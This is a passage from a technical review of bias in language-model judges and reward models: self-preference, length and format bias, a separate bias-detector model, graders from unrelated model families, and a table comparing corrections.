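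Strategies that improved agreement with people didn't always reduce bias. Step-by-step reasoning reduced format bias from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. But the average preference for padded answers rose from +0.18 under the baseline to +0.30 with reasoning and +0.33 with the combined strategy. GPT-4o, which had almost no length bias at first, moved from −0.04 to +0.26 with reasoning. A wordy generator could therefore gain more undeserved credit from a judge that agrees better with human labels.

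Format bias also depended on the subject. Claude and Gemini Pro chose the formatted version of every maths answer. In creative writing, Claude had no preference and GPT-4o preferred plain prose. A generator that formats heavily would benefit most on a leaderboard of technical questions.

Soumik included generator preference among the biases, but the evidence is limited. An early version of the paper gives baseline results for 50 pairs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 answered the same question. Positive scores mean the judge chose Gemini's answer more often.

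| Judge | Preference for Gemini Pro's answers |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.56 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.22 |
| GPT-4o | −0.48 |

Soumik describes Gemini Pro's result as the opposite of self-preference. But Claude's answers may have been better. The two judges from other companies averaged −0.29, so Gemini Pro was close to neutral by their standard. Gemini Flash was 0.85 above that average, which suggests a strong family preference, though some of the difference could be due to position because Gemini's answer always came first. The revised study added 100 pairs so that every judge could compare answers from its own family with others. When discussing the strategies' side effects, Soumik covers only format and length, so it is unclear whether any strategy reduces generator preference.

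Yang, Hu and colleagues provide the best evidence that prompting can help. Their prompt, which asks for five qualities to be judged separately, reduced self-preference by about a third in four strongly biased judges. Soumik's similar rubric hardly changed agreement with people. Both results could be true, since a judge can become fairer to rival models without becoming much more accurate overall.

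The main results also leave out the panel of judges from different families, the strategy most likely to dilute self-preference. Jain and colleagues did compare voting with their regression on human labels. According to *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a summary of that research, the regression had a lower maximum error than any voting rule, even with the smallest set of labels, but it doesn't correct self-preference.

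### A separate model that looks for bias

In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (2025), Yang, Bao and colleagues leave the judge unchanged and add a second model, the *reasoning-based bias detector*. The detector takes the question, the answers and the judge's verdict, and outputs an analysis and a label for whether the verdict is biased. If it detects bias, the judge receives the analysis and produces a new verdict. This repeats until the detector finds no bias or reaches a fixed limit on repetitions.

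The researchers trained detectors with between 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters on about 1,670 analyses from a larger reasoning model. The training covered length bias, position bias, *bandwagon* bias (a false claim in the prompt that 90% of people prefer the wrong answer) and *sentiment* bias (a gloomy tone in the right answer and a cheerful one in the wrong answers), but not generator preference.

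With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the experiment compared the 8-billion-parameter detector with a prompt that warned the judge about the bias and with judges fine-tuned on evaluation data. The table shows accuracy, except for position bias, where it shows how often the judge was right in both orders of the answers.

| Bias | No correction | Warning in the prompt | Fine-tuned Skywork judge | Bias detector |
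|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 56.2% | 57.6% | 59.2% | 94.0% |
| Position | 53.4% | 55.8% | 60.6% | 61.4% |
| Bandwagon | 65.6% | 66.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% |
| Sentiment | 86.1% | 85.6% | 61.4% | 90.0% |

The warning had almost no effect, and Barzdukas and colleagues found the same for self-preference. The Skywork judge, also built on Llama 3.1 70B, did better on length and position but much worse on sentiment. Prometheus 2, another fine-tuned judge, did worse than the uncorrected Llama on all four tests and got 1.4% of the bandwagon pairs right. These judges were trained on general evaluation data, so the comparison doesn't show how the detector would compare with training on debiasing pairs.

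The large gain on length may have little to do with detecting bias. The length test uses school maths problems in which the correct option is cut to its final answer and the wrong option keeps its full working. A detector built on a reasoning model can often solve such problems, so its analysis may reveal to the judge which answer is right. An experiment supports this explanation, as GPT-4o's accuracy on the length test rose from 71.6% to 76.4% with only the detector's yes-or-no label, and to 91.2% with the full analysis.

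The detector still worked on a version of the test where the longer answer was always correct, so it had not just learned to prefer short answers. But it helped much less on outside benchmarks. On LLMBar and JudgeBench, the 8-billion-parameter detector raised the average accuracy of eight judges by 1 to 2 points, and the 14-billion-parameter one raised it by 5 to 11.

Extending the method to generator preference would require examples of verdicts that are wrong because of which model wrote the answer. The detector is also a language model, so it could introduce a preference for its own model family while removing another bias.

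### A grader from a different lineage

The simplest alternative is to choose a grader unrelated to the generators. This removes the most direct source of family preference, but on a leaderboard that covers every major developer, any major developer's model is related to at least one entry. An unrelated grader can also be unfair. For example, the Llama-based Skywork reward model overrated a small Gemma model.

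A reward model from a different lineage than the model being trained can be a worse choice for training, even if it is more accurate. Malik and colleagues used the same Tulu model to test reward models in best-of-*n* sampling, with 16 answers per prompt, and in PPO. Scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-*n* results across 113 reward models, but for the 17 reward models used in PPO, the scores did not predict well which of the good ones would produce the best trained model.

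The table shows four of the 17. The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so only figures in the same column are comparable. The Tulu model's average on the PPO tasks was 54.1 before training.

| Base model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-*n* | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Skywork and Tulu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
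| Tulu 3 8B | Skywork only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu only | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |

The Llama-based reward model was the best of the 17 at picking from the Tulu model's answers, but training with it barely improved the model. The Tulu-based reward model in the last row scored 23 points lower on the benchmark but produced a far better model. The first two reward models were trained on the same data, with the same learning rate and number of passes, so the base model probably explains the difference between them.

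A constant bonus for Tulu's answers cancels out in training but not in rankings. With a bonus of 0.5, two Tulu answers worth 2.0 and 1.0 score 2.5 and 1.5, so the gap between them is still one point. But an answer worth 2.2 from another generator now ranks below the first Tulu answer.

That explains why a related grader does no harm in training, but not why the Llama-based one did so badly. One possible reason is that the model changes during training. Best-of-*n* sampling tests the reward model only on answers from the original Tulu model, while PPO keeps producing new kinds of answer. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that this drift makes a reward model less reliable and can cause PPO to stagnate early. The paper retrains the reward model during PPO, giving more weight to the existing examples that most resemble the current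 model's answers.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) also found that reward models work better when their training data resemble the answers they will score. In the experiment, a Llama-based reward model was used to train a Qwen model. The Qwen model's win rate was 26.8% when the reward model was trained on Qwen's own answers and 22.4% when it was trained on Gemini 2.5 Pro's better ones. GPT-4.1 both labelled the preference data and judged the results, but the HealthBench score was also lower with Gemini's answers, at 0.280 compared with 0.304.

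Mismatched data may explain why the Tulu-based reward model trained only on Skywork data did worse in PPO. It can't by itself explain the Llama-based model's result, because that model was trained on the same data as its Tulu-based counterpart. A reward model built on Tulu may stay accurate for longer as the Tulu model's answers change, but Malik and colleagues didn't test this.

Another possibility is that the Llama-based reward model ranks answers well but gives them scores that are too close together. Best-of-*n* sampling uses only the order of the scores, while PPO also depends on the size of the gaps. The researchers repeated the training after lowering the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model from 0.05 to 0.0325. In theory, this has the same effect as widening every gap between scores to about 1.5 times its size. The Llama-based reward models still did worse,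 so a modest difference in scale probably isn't the main cause.

These results come from one starting model, and the reward models were more closely related than the comparison suggests. Combining models with different tokenizers is complicated, so Malik and colleagues used only reward models with Tulu's tokenizer in PPO, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct shares Tulu's pretrained base. The experiment therefore shows that a fairly closely related model can be a poor match, but it doesn't test a Qwen-based or Gemma-based grader.

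*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) suggests that a close match between the reward model and the model it trains isn't always necessary. A Llama 3.1 model trained by PPO with POLAR-7B, a reward model with its own pretraining stage, improved by 9.0% on average across 20 benchmarks. The comparison didn't include a version of POLAR built on Llama, which might have done better.

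A developer can train the generator with a related reward model, then use an unrelated judge or panel to compare the generator with other models.

### What each correction requires

The table groups the corrections by the access and data that they need.

| Correction | What it needs | What it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt | A judge that follows the prompt | About a third of self-preference in strongly biased judges | The rest of the self-preference |
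| Bias detector | A second trained model | Errors from length, position, bandwagon and sentiment | Generator preference, which is untested |
| Length correction | Scores for a few hundred answers | Credit for length | Preference for familiar wording |
| UDA | Several judges for training, then one | Disagreement between judges | Preferences that the judges share |
| CaLLM | The judge's probabilities and thousands of human labels | Calibration errors linked to model family, position or length | Errors in small groups and the labellers' own biases |
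| Human labels for the new generator | A sample of its answers, labelled by experts | Average bias towards that generator | Errors on individual answers |
| Reward model ensemble | Several reward models | Random error and opposing preferences | Shared preferences |
| Panel | Several judges | Much of one member's self-preference | Shared mistakes |
| CHARM | The reward model's weights and human ratings of both generators | Average excess credit for one generator | Differences between that generator's answers |
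| OffsetBias and similar data | The grader's weights and specially written pairs | Credit for attractive but wrong answers | A possible new bias against the model that wrote them |
| Steering vector | Access to the judge's activations and examples of biased verdicts | Most unjustified choices of its own answer | Many new errors, because it also reverses correct choices |
| Reward head edit | The reward model's weights and examples of each feature | Credit for named features of style | Preferences unrelated to those features |

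Some of these corrections could work together because they address different causes. For example, a developer could remove the effect of length from each judge's scores before combining them in a panel. But combining corrections can also make results worse. In Soumik's study, the combined strategy did best on MT-Bench, but on LLMBar it scored 9 points lower than step-by-step reasoning alone.
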